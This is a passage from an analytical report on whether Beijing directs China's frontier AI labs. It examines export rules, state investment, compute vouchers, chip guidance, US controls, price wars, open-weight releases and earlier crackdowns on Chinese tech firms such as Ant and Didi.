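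The ban's effect depends on how officials define the prohibited item. A general model that is good at programming can usually also write malicious code. If "AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code" means tools built for that purpose, the ban hardly affects the large labs, which don't sell such tools. If it includes any model that can do this well, the strongest open-weight models would eventually fall under the ban, and the automatic licence wouldn't help them because prohibited technologies can't be licensed. The lawyers who took part in the discussions say companies now most want clearer guidance on how to apply the rules.

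Even the broad interpretation would limit only exports. A lab could still train the model, use it internally and offer it to customers in China without breaking the export rules.

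## State plans, money and chips

Registration, travel limits and export rules mostly restrict what Chinese labs may do. Officials can also influence what labs choose to build, through national plans, investment, cheap computing power and government contracts. A lab can turn most of these down, so whether they amount to state direction depends largely on what it would lose by refusing.

### Plans that reward use

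In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus, telling ministries and local governments to spread AI through six areas, including research, industry and public administration. The targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Both targets measure how widely people use AI, so a province could meet them with models a year behind the best American ones.

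The plan helps labs find customers, because a hospital or steelworks is more willing to buy AI when its superiors want to see it in use. In return, officials expect products that these customers can use. Many firms were already moving toward such products. The East Asian Institute's *China’s AI takes off* (2026) describes applications such as robotics, autonomous driving and smart manufacturing as the strongest part of China's AI industry. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and adoption partly to official priorities and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. A firm that can't afford the largest models has good reason to sell useful smaller ones, regardless of what the State Council recommends.

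The 2017 national AI plan also gives reason to doubt that planners choose what labs build. The science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to a national AI team that year. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which later became famous for their models, didn't exist yet.

MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found that semiconductors get the most state support, while Beijing leaves the development of software frameworks to the big technology companies. This division makes sense because officials can see what a leading chip factory looks like and pay for a Chinese one, but they don't know what design the next good model will need.

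### Public funds and competing cities

The state is a very large investor in young technology companies. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, central and local government funds invested $912 billion in strategic industries such as AI over the past decade. Local governments often manage these funds, which also operate in poorer regions where private investors rarely go.

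Private money has meanwhile become scarcer. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* reports that private equity and venture capital collapsed after 2021. Government-led funds supplied 41% of fund capital in 2023, up from 30% in 2020, and the share rises to 78% if state-owned companies are included. Founders who raise Chinese venture capital will therefore often receive some state money, even from privately managed funds.

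ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms and allocation of government funding now "disproportionately determine what gets built". That is plausible for a small robotics firm with one willing investor, but less convincing for a lab that dozens of investors want to back.

Cities also compete for AI companies. Shenzhen set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, and Hangzhou announced its own support plan. Companies get capital, usually in exchange for shares, and cities hope to get the jobs and growth by which superiors judge local leaders.

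Charles Sun, who studies relations between the Chinese state and business, treats this rivalry as part of how the system works. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a separate 4.5 billion yuan Shenzhen technology package as an attempt to outdo Hangzhou and Beijing rather than a response to a central directive. Sun compares it to China's zero-Covid campaigns, when local officials went much further than the central government had originally required.

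This makes it hard to say who is in charge. Beijing says AI is important, and dozens of local governments compete to show their support. A lab can use this competition to bargain, and may find better terms elsewhere if one city demands too much. Local rivalry also makes a slowdown harder to arrange, because a mayor who held back a lab for safety reasons would risk losing it to another city.

### Vouchers and chip guidance

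Several cities issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for computing power. Sun gives the terms of three programmes:

| Programme | Money available | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, first batch, March 2025 | Nearly 200 million yuan for about 40 firms | Up to 10 million yuan each |
| Yizhuang zone, Beijing | 100 million yuan a year | 40% of costs with Chinese chips, 30% otherwise; cap of 20 million yuan per firm |
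| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | 30% of costs with Chinese computing, 20% otherwise |

The average award in Shenzhen was about 5 million yuan, or $750,000, which is a lot for a small company but close to nothing for the largest developers. The three programmes add up to about 550 million yuan, while Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan between July and September 2026 alone, as Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

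The higher rates are meant to encourage firms to use Chinese chips, and Sun thinks the difference is worth millions of yuan over a year of training. But the cap limits this effect. In Yizhuang, a company that spends 50 million yuan on computing would get back 20 million if it used Chinese chips and 15 million if it used foreign ones. If the same cap applies to both rates, the advantage shrinks as spending rises above that level and disappears at about 67 million yuan, or $10 million. A lab training frontier models almost certainly spends more than that in a year, so the voucher would give it no reason to switch.

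Officials have also used more direct means than vouchers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made for the Chinese market.

The pressure seems to vary with supply. In 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes Beijing as reportedly hesitant to buy it while China's own chip industry was accelerating. But Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published that September, noted that access to H200s appeared to be easing and shipments had begun in August. Beijing apparently wants its labs to have enough foreign chips to keep up, but not so many that Chinese chipmakers lose their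 customers.

A lab that buys Chinese chips gets a supply that Washington can't cut off, but it has to rewrite software built for Nvidia's products and often accept slower hardware. This can delay models, but it isn't restraint, because officials accept the delay to build a domestic chip industry that would later let the labs go faster.

### Contracts, shares and Party committees

Government contracts bring a lab revenue and a reference that helps it win other customers, but they may be less useful as a source of training data. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined procurement contracts and regulations and found that they tightly control how firms may use government data. This casts doubt on the common suggestion among scholars that a firm selling surveillance software to the police, for example, could train better models on police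 records. Firms often rely instead on public, synthetic or proprietary data. If that is typical, a lab that loses its state customers loses income but not an irreplaceable source of training data.

Cheng and Lim also found that the state, as a shareholder, usually holds a minority stake and influences big decisions through board seats or preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the company. The newer labs' ownership fits this pattern. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership, found in August that Liang Wenfeng held 81.6% of DeepSeek and that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of its Beijing company. Eighteen government bodies had stakes totalling another 18.1% of the Moonshot company, some through several layers of ownership. Even if all 18 voted together, they couldn't outvote Yang on an ordinary resolution.

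Special rights can give the state influence through a much smaller stake, which observers call a golden share. In 2021 state investors, including a fund that the CAC had helped set up, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The deal predates ByteDance's chatbot and probably had more to do with news and video than with AI.

Party committees inside companies are another channel of influence. The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned firms, the committee discusses major decisions before managers make them. A private lab's committee has no comparable legal role, though it may include senior managers and can pass messages between the Party and the company. It isn't publicly known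 whether such a committee has ever delayed or changed a model.

State shareholding is also less distinctively Chinese than it was. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was discussing possible stakes in OpenAI and other American labs while China's national AI fund was finalising talks to invest in DeepSeek. In China, though, other parts of the state may be able to stop a founder from leaving the country, so a state investor can have more influence than the size of its stake suggests.

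### The compute gap

The labs need money mostly for computing power. The best-known numbers come from leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with DeepSeek's investors in the spring of 2026. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about 5% of their computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

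Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported them. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the comments spread online, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round. The timing suggests the leak was at least awkward for the company.

The 5% figure is for DeepSeek relative to its American rivals. At the national level, Rhodium Group expects Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about 17% of the roughly $800 billion in the United States. That would be a 103% increase for China, which implies about 460 billion yuan in 2025.

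Both figures could be right, partly because Chinese computing power is spread among more labs. If China's spending were 17% of America's, and six Chinese labs and three American labs each got an equal share of their country's total, each Chinese lab would have about 9% as much as each American one. The real distribution is far from equal, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have much more than DeepSeek.

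In *China's AI financing gap*, Stan (2026) quotes Liang as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Liang thought the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the most advanced Chinese ones used tens of billions. DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

Liang wanted money from his audience, so he had a reason to blame the gap on a lack of it. His estimate of the lag is also longer than the eight months that CAISI found for V4 Pro. In the minutes, he attributes every difference in talent and models to computing power. But in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, also unconfirmed, he says that expanding the supply of high-quality labelled data is limited mainly by time, and that more money or chips wouldn't speed it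 up. Computing power is probably the largest constraint on Chinese labs but not the only one.

Money constrains even the largest Chinese technology companies. Rhodium found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies face similar constraints and have borrowed heavily through the bond market, which Chinese AI firms have barely used. Rhodium expects further expansion in China to depend on the stock market, because more aggressive state investment would probably go to chips rather than frontier labs.

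### What Washington changed in November

Chinese labs had partly avoided the chip shortage by renting chips abroad. A customer in Shenzhen could legally use an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre, because American export rules restricted where chips were sent but not who used them remotely.

The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify the end users behind the Chinese companies they serve. Sellers also need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. ABC News reports that the rule took effect immediately, while The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) dates it to 19 November.

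The labs expect the new rule to affect them quickly. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and that losing all its overseas computing could stretch this to a year or more. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the rule could delay it into 2027. Alibaba warned that some of its plans for data centres abroad might suffer.

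An extra six months for Moonshot would match the longest delays that the CAC's approval process caused in 2023. The US government may therefore soon slow some Chinese labs as much as China's own regulators ever have, though neither government has decided that the models are too dangerous to build.

Z.ai's response suggests that the rule will affect models' capability less than their size. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large. The rule also gives Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own chips, according to experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

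### Does scarcity make labs follow the state?

Sun argues that American controls strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. When foreign chips become scarce, Chinese firms rely more on domestic computing, which the state subsidises and partly channels through its own programmes. The cheapest option is then also the one officials prefer, so firms follow official priorities without being ordered to. They also look for capability wherever they can get it, including by distilling American models. The US government responds by tightening controls, which makes firms depend even more on domestic computing.

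He adds that the argument holds only while Chinese computing is good enough to train competitive models, since a firm that depends on inadequate chips will fail. In May 2026 he thought China had not reached that point.

DeepSeek doesn't fit this argument well. Until the spring of 2026 it relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth, according to The Information (2026). It became one of the best-known labs in the world without a state investor, and in the leaked transcript Liang tells investors that "the government won’t give me a single cent". He was explaining why DeepSeek has to earn money, so he presumably meant grants rather than investment. Alibaba doesn't fit well either. It funds its models from a large commercial business, and its AI cloud and computing revenue alone reached almost 61 billion yuan in the third quarter.

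Sun writes that most Chinese AI companies train on subsidised computing and depend on government and state-enterprise customers for revenue. This may be true of the hundreds of smaller firms with a registered chatbot, but the vouchers are far too small for it to be true of the frontier labs. When those labs ran short of chips, several rented computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, which left them less dependent on the Chinese government but more exposed to the US government.

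Later events support the argument better. The Information linked DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money to alarm at Anthropic's Mythos, and state-owned investors supplied a much larger share of its second round than of its first. DeepSeek had not needed outside money before, but keeping up had become too expensive for its founder alone, and the state was among those willing to invest. But Tencent invested far more than the national AI fund did, so DeepSeek had alternatives to state money.

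The November rule could make Sun's account more accurate by removing the labs' option to rent abroad. Their most obvious alternative is Huawei, whose newest systems Liang reportedly considers comparable with Nvidia's on performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. If there are too few Huawei chips for everyone, somebody has to decide who gets them, and officials who made that decision would have far more influence over a frontier lab than a 20 million yuan voucher gives them. But the same shortage could also mean that Sun's condition no longer holds. An early sign of that would be Moonshot taking a year between releases.

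A lab that fully depended on the state would follow the state's priorities, which are currently AI adoption, domestic chips and acceptable content. Its dependence would make it easier for Beijing to slow the lab down, but would not give Beijing a reason to do so.

### Orchestration or partnership

In one of two broad accounts of how these channels fit together, Beijing coordinates them. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. He thinks the party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay that also appeared in American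 Affairs, gives local rivalry more weight but still describes China's leaders as organising "the many arms of the state" behind the industry.

Cheng and Lim describe a partnership between government and firms. Central leaders set goals, local governments offer firms money to pursue them, and the firms help shape the rules. Officials get their influence mostly by negotiating with companies whose skills they lack.

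The first account fits chips well. Beijing has a clear target for them, gives them most of its support and sometimes tells companies what not to buy. The partnership account is a better fit for the models themselves. Liang complains in the transcript that far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, all doing much the same work with thinly spread resources. He expects three or four serious competitors to remain after a price war. A planner with a twentieth or even a sixth of the American resources would probably have concentrated them years ago. Beijing may tolerate the duplication because it believes competition produces better companies, but in that case it has chosen to let competition among the labs determine who builds what.

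The partnership account also has weaknesses. Cheng and Lim relied on company constitutions, contracts, policy documents and press reports, and they acknowledge that public information can't capture every channel of influence. A company's constitution would not record a phone call telling an engineer not to travel, for example. Their case studies are also mostly of established firms such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, not the startups that now publish many of the strongest open models. The state may have more power in the partnership than the documents suggest.

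The accounts also differ on how a slowdown would work. If Beijing orchestrates the labs, it could give them a different goal. If it bargains with them, it would have to offer something they need or threaten to withhold it, and for most frontier labs that is now more likely to be chips than money. Late deliveries from a Chinese chipmaker would slow a training run even without a published rule.

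## How far Chinese labs compete with one another

If Beijing lets competition decide who builds what, the labs should behave like commercial rivals. They would probably respond to a rival's price cut within days, hire away its engineers, copy whatever made it famous and spend heavily to attract users who may not stay.

State direction would look more like a division of labour. One lab might be assigned video and another programming, the strongest team would get most of the scarce chips, and a lab that departed from its assigned role would be penalised. State direction and competition can also coexist, since officials could set a goal and let companies compete to reach it. The most useful facts are therefore those that would be surprising under one account but not the other.

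### Who registers AI products

The CAC's register of public AI products is the closest thing to a census of Chinese developers. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, updated to November 2025, from the register's lists of generative AI services and of algorithms that produce text, images, video or audio. Qian found that private companies had dominated since 2023, both in developing models and in launching products based on existing ones. State bodies had become more active but remained secondary. China Mobile had registered three models, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven. Universities mostly built specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University.

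Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools registered by April 2025 and linked 834 of them, about 22%, to state-affiliated organisations. Its definition of state-affiliated included companies in which a state fund holds shares alongside private investors. DeepSeek would meet that definition today because the national AI fund has invested, although Liang Wenfeng still controls the company. The state's share could therefore rise a lot without any change in who makes the decisions. Trivium warns of errors because it identified state ties largely through automated database searches. Qian's count relied partly on Trivium's data, so the two aren't independent.

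Both are good evidence that state organisations don't build most of China's registered AI products, but weaker evidence about state direction, because officials can direct a company they don't own. The register is also least informative about frontier AI. It lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as a single entry and omits military research, internal company systems and overseas products. Local subsidies for registration probably inflate the numbers too.

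Qian also concludes that the leading developers are following different paths rather than all racing to build larger language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on general text models, and their founders talk about artificial general intelligence. Most of the others register products close to their existing business, with Alibaba leaning towards shopping and Tencent towards entertainment.

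Trivium read an earlier set of records differently. About 55% of the tools it counted were general-purpose or multimedia systems, and most big technology firms were building their own underlying models. The term "large model" appeared in 971 records, though Trivium suspects that most of these described lightly modified copies of well-known models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had already complained in 2023 that China needed a million AI applications but not 100 large models.

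Both findings can be true if companies sell different products built on fairly similar models. The register describes what each product is for, but a shopping assistant and a video-game character could run on almost the same language model. The register is therefore decent evidence of commercial variety but poor evidence that the labs are taking different scientific approaches.

The dates in the register suggest imitation. Qian noticed that registrations of products using existing models jumped about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and registrations of new models jumped about six months after. Reviewing a product that uses an existing model takes two or three months, so many companies must have applied within weeks of R1's release. Reviewing a new model takes two to five months, so those developers probably applied one to four months after the release.

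Qian thinks the state may have been behind an earlier wave of new developers in mid-2023. That year's approval backlog could also explain the wave.

### Price cuts and free milk tea

Price cuts are the easiest form of rivalry to date. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Two years later it happened again. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, and Lin describe six companies cutting prices or offering discounts in about four weeks:

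| Date in 2026 | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | DeepSeek | V4 Pro 75% cheaper, permanently |
| Late May | Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 up to 99% cheaper |
| Early to mid-June | Tencent | Its Hy-MT2-Pro model nearly 70% cheaper |
| By mid-June | MiniMax | Newly released M3 models at half price |
| By mid-June | Alibaba | 50% off Qwen3.7-Max in a sales promotion |
| 15 June | ByteDance | A smaller Seedance 2.0 at half the price of the standard version |

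Falling costs explain some of this. A technician quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said that DeepSeek's V4 series needed only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation. That would justify charging less for V4 than for the older models. But CAISI was already testing V4 Pro in April, so the efficiency gain doesn't explain why DeepSeek cut the model's price by 75% in late May. An unnamed industry insider told the same newspaper that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of electricity. If so, it hardly covered the cost of the chips, let alone of training the next model, and competition for users seems the better explanation.

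Labs also pay people to try their chatbots. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu planned to spend 4.5 billion yuan ($649 million) on cash incentives over the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Semafor's *China puts tech freebies to the test during Lunar New Year*. That is more than five times what Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing's Yizhuang zone together offer in compute vouchers in a year. ByteDance offered prizes including humanoid robots and electric vehicles.

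The subsidies attracted users, at least briefly. On 7 February, Alibaba's Qwen app had 73.5 million daily users, against 78.7 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). But Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a 19-year-old delivery driver, normally a loyal Doubao user, who tried Qwen to get free milk tea and didn't use it again after he got the tea.

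By August Chinese labs also faced pressure from abroad. OpenAI had just made its largest price cut, and Chinese labs were adjusting their own terms, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). On 13 August DeepSeek announced separate rates for busy and quiet hours, with the quiet hours at half price. A lab with spare computing power would have less reason to steer customers away from busy hours, so the chip shortage probably limits how far the price war can go.

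A price war matters for restraint mainly through its effect on the race to build better models. Selling a model at or below cost leaves a lab less money to train the next one, which could slow it down. But a price war also increases the reward for releasing a better model, because a lab that is clearly ahead doesn't have to match its competitors' discounts.

### Staff and capital

Labs also compete for researchers. Lin writes that all of China's frontier AI industry lies within a two-hour flight, and that companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have recruited rivals' researchers with offers in the millions. He thinks this wastes effort because firms take each other's best people instead of training new ones. The larger effect on restraint may be that researchers take their know-how with them. A lab can't count on keeping a new technique to itself for long, so it has less room to delay a release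 for extra testing.

Companies keep joining the competition. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build large language models from scratch. The newcomers compete with existing labs for researchers and chips.

Competition for capital is easiest to follow at DeepSeek. In June 2026 it closed its first outside funding round at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). By November its valuation was about $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), based on company records.

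DeepSeek had wanted about 50 billion yuan from the second round and raised more than twice that. 凤凰网 gives two reasons for the increase. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai had already fallen markedly, partly because pre-listing investors had become free to sell. A lab that expects money to become scarce has good reason to raise it now, and probably to release something impressive first.

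Some labs also own stakes in their rivals. Tencent and Meituan both invested in DeepSeek while training their own models, so Tencent gains a little if DeepSeek beats it. The vehicle for the second round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and Tencent supplied about 9.6% of the vehicle's money, which works out to less than 2% of the company. The state investors supplied 27%, which works out to just under 5% of the company.

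### Why some labs publish their weights

Open weights are a good test of whether the state directs Chinese labs, because Xi has praised openness and published Chinese models serve several national aims. If officials decided what the labs release, the labs' policies should be similar.

Chinese labs differ in which models they publish. ByteDance keeps the models behind Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sells access to it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese press report from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish everything, while management gave more weight to revenue from paid access. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer. This account is secondhand, but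 it describes a dispute about money and engineering in which officials play no part.

Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a ChinaTalk interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024. Z.ai changed its mind about openness because a competitor, DeepSeek, became famous with R1. Z.ai's leaders realised that a lab could win fame with an open model and still earn money from paid access and partnerships, or as Li put it, "expand the cake first and then take a bite". Li added that openness also helped the company gain trust in the American market, where "people just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese.

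Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a commercial restriction. Xinhua reports that the licence lets organisations with small or medium computing resources run the model themselves, but limits how large cloud companies may sell it as a service. Without this limit, a company like Alibaba could rent out K3 to its own cloud customers and keep the revenue. The restriction makes sense for Moonshot, but a government whose main aim was to spread Chinese models as widely as possible would be unlikely to want it.

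Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing's support for open weights is a deliberate national strategy. They point out that publishing the weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to the weights, and government and military users can run the models offline on classified data. Developing countries that adopt Chinese models may also come to accept Chinese technical standards.

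All of this could be true even if no one in Beijing told a lab to publish. Cheung and Wang accept that the firms have their own reasons to publish "even without a push from Beijing". Officials might not need every lab to publish as long as enough of them do, which would explain why they tolerate ByteDance keeping Doubao closed. But in that case, officials are approving what companies have chosen. ByteDance's choice is hard to reconcile with officials doing more than that, especially since the state has the right to appoint a director at one of the company's subsidiaries.

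### The campaign against price wars

Chinese commentators call this kind of competition *neijuan*, or involution, meaning rivalry that destroys profits without producing much innovation. The government is campaigning against it across the economy, but with little visible effect on AI so far.

In August 2025 an NDRC official promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI (Fortune, 2025), referring to provinces duplicating each other's projects. The official didn't mention the prices labs charge.

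The campaign came closest to the labs on 13 February 2026, in the middle of the New Year giveaways. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices competition and pricing, summoned seven internet platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's video app Douyin, and told them to rein in aggressive promotions, according to *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026). The other three platforms sell goods or deliver meals, and specialist labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot weren't on the list. The regulator's published warning, as Cheng relays it, doesn't mention AI.

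Caixin Global nevertheless connects the summons to the AI giveaways, which seems reasonable given who was spending the most. Four days after the meeting, Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions. It may have thought the warning was mainly about shopping and food delivery, since a milk tea promotion seems too minor a reason to openly defy the regulator.

The campaign's later steps concern other industries. In July, 新京报's *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026) listed draft rules on food-delivery subsidies and on mergers in the car, solar and battery industries. In September, the NDRC and the market regulator published a method for determining whether a company is illegally selling below cost, but it applies to manufacturers (Yu, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*, 2026). Later that month, the regulator's deputy head, Shu Wei, said officials had handled 29,000 cases involving shoddy,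 low-priced goods by the end of August, and that price wars couldn't win the future (中国网, *如何整治“内卷式”竞争？*, 2026).

No outlet seems to have reported officials acting against an AI lab over its model prices, though a minor case could easily have gone unnoticed. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, presented the June price cuts as a sign of technical progress. Officials probably welcome cheap AI because it helps them meet the AI Plus adoption targets. They would be more likely to inspect a solar company that priced its panels near the cost of the electricity used to make them than an AI lab that priced its models the same way.

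The February summons is still some evidence against state direction, because a government that had ordered the giveaways wouldn't have needed to restrain them. But the summons concerned only promotions, and officials could leave marketing to the companies while steering their research.

The companies might even have welcomed a firmer order. Each pays for giveaways largely because the others do, so a ban covering all of them would save them money, much as the fine in the two-lab example left both labs better off. They could benefit from a slower pace of development for the same reason, but as OpenAI's price cut shows, some of their competitors are outside Beijing's reach.

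### The case for state direction

The opposing case begins with national goals. Lin, who argues against it, says the logic of the 2017 AI plan was that Beijing would supply capital, mobilise firms and recruit talent to lead the world by 2030. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant, and the party-state has the legal means to make companies cooperate. Even Lin claims only that market forces drive China's rise in AI as much as the state does.

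Leaders also meet founders in person. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, and the following month Xi received him in Beijing with other entrepreneurs, including the founders of Alibaba and Tencent. These invitations look more like recognition of DeepSeek's success than a way to assign it a task, because it had already built the models that made it famous, without a state investor. Still, leaders could easily give a founder unpublished instructions at such a meeting.

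The terms of DeepSeek's first funding round are better evidence of special treatment for the state. According to 凤凰网, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds, give up its voting rights and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The fund was exempt from these conditions even though it provided only about 2% of the money. That suggests the state can get better terms than the size of its investment would justify, but it doesn't show whether the fund has used its position to influence a model.

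Many of the facts people cite in this argument fit both accounts:

| Fact | If labs are racing commercially | If the state is directing them |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the strongest models have open weights | Labs win fame and foreign users | Chinese technology and standards spread |
| AI keeps getting cheaper | Labs are fighting for customers | More people adopt AI, as AI Plus intends |
| New Year giveaways reached smaller cities | Large cities have fewer new users left | AI spreads to people slower to adopt it |
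| State funds invest in DeepSeek | DeepSeek needs money for chips | Officials want a say in the company |
| Moonshot released K3 in the week of the World AI Conference | The event brings publicity | The event is a national showcase |

Commercial competition explains the remaining facts more easily than state direction does. Officials directing the industry would have little reason to want labs to take each other's researchers, build overlapping models with scarce chips or write licences to keep larger Chinese companies from profiting. Beijing may still have chosen to leave these matters to competition. Cheung and Wang quote Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describing such an arrangement, in which "the government sets the stage, the market operates".

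The leadership may well see it that way, but a government that relies on competition to produce better models also lets the competitors set much of the timetable. When DeepSeek cuts its prices or Moonshot releases a stronger model, the other labs have to respond, whether or not the government wants them to speed up.

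## Earlier cases in which Beijing halted its own technology firms

Between November 2020 and mid-2022, Beijing stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, kept the country's biggest ride-hailing company from signing up new customers, and closed most of a $100 billion tutoring industry. These cases are good evidence that officials could halt an AI lab but weaker evidence that they would, because the reasons for intervening had little to do with dangerous technology. The closest precedent for restraint is a smaller case from 2018 involving gene-edited babies.

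### A share sale and a ride-hailing app

Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) put the offering at $35 billion. In late October, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech attacking China's financial regulation. Regulators then summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, and on 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites that meeting and a change in the regulatory environment, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing.

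Ant called off the sale and arranged refunds for investors. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as a decision by Ant and its underwriters that the exchange respected. If officials told a lab to delay a model, outsiders might similarly hear only that the lab had decided to wait.

The ride-hailing company Didi completed its share sale in New York at the end of June 2021. It had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), which gives the later decision in English. Two days after the listing, the CAC, which now also registers chatbots, opened a cybersecurity review of the company. Didi had to stop registering new users, and app stores removed 26 of its apps in July, the South China Morning Post reported.

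A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for illegally collecting and handling personal data, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi could not sign up new users again until January 2023, after an 18-month suspension. By then it had left the New York exchange, and its market share had fallen from 90% before the clampdown to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023).

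The suspension began to hurt Didi a year before the CAC announced any penalty. Months without new users could also harm an AI lab far more than a fine, by ruining its standing with investors. But the case also shows a weakness in monitoring. The CAC dated Didi's violations back to June 2015 and accused the company of feigning compliance with regulators' instructions, which a large firm had apparently been able to do for some time.

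### Tutoring and video games

In July 2021 the government went further and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, requiring the companies that offered it to become non-profits. They couldn't raise capital or teach at weekends or during school holidays, according to China Daily, and listed companies couldn't invest in them. Officials wanted to relieve pressure on children and reduce what parents spent. The three largest tutoring companies had employed more than 170,000 people, Taipei Times (2024) reported.

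Tutoring companies complied quickly. By late October, the city of Beijing had 60% fewer after-school training institutions, according to the Australian Department of Education. China Daily's *New rules ease burden on school students* cites later education ministry figures showing that the numbers of online and offline academic tutoring institutions had each fallen by about 84% nationwide.

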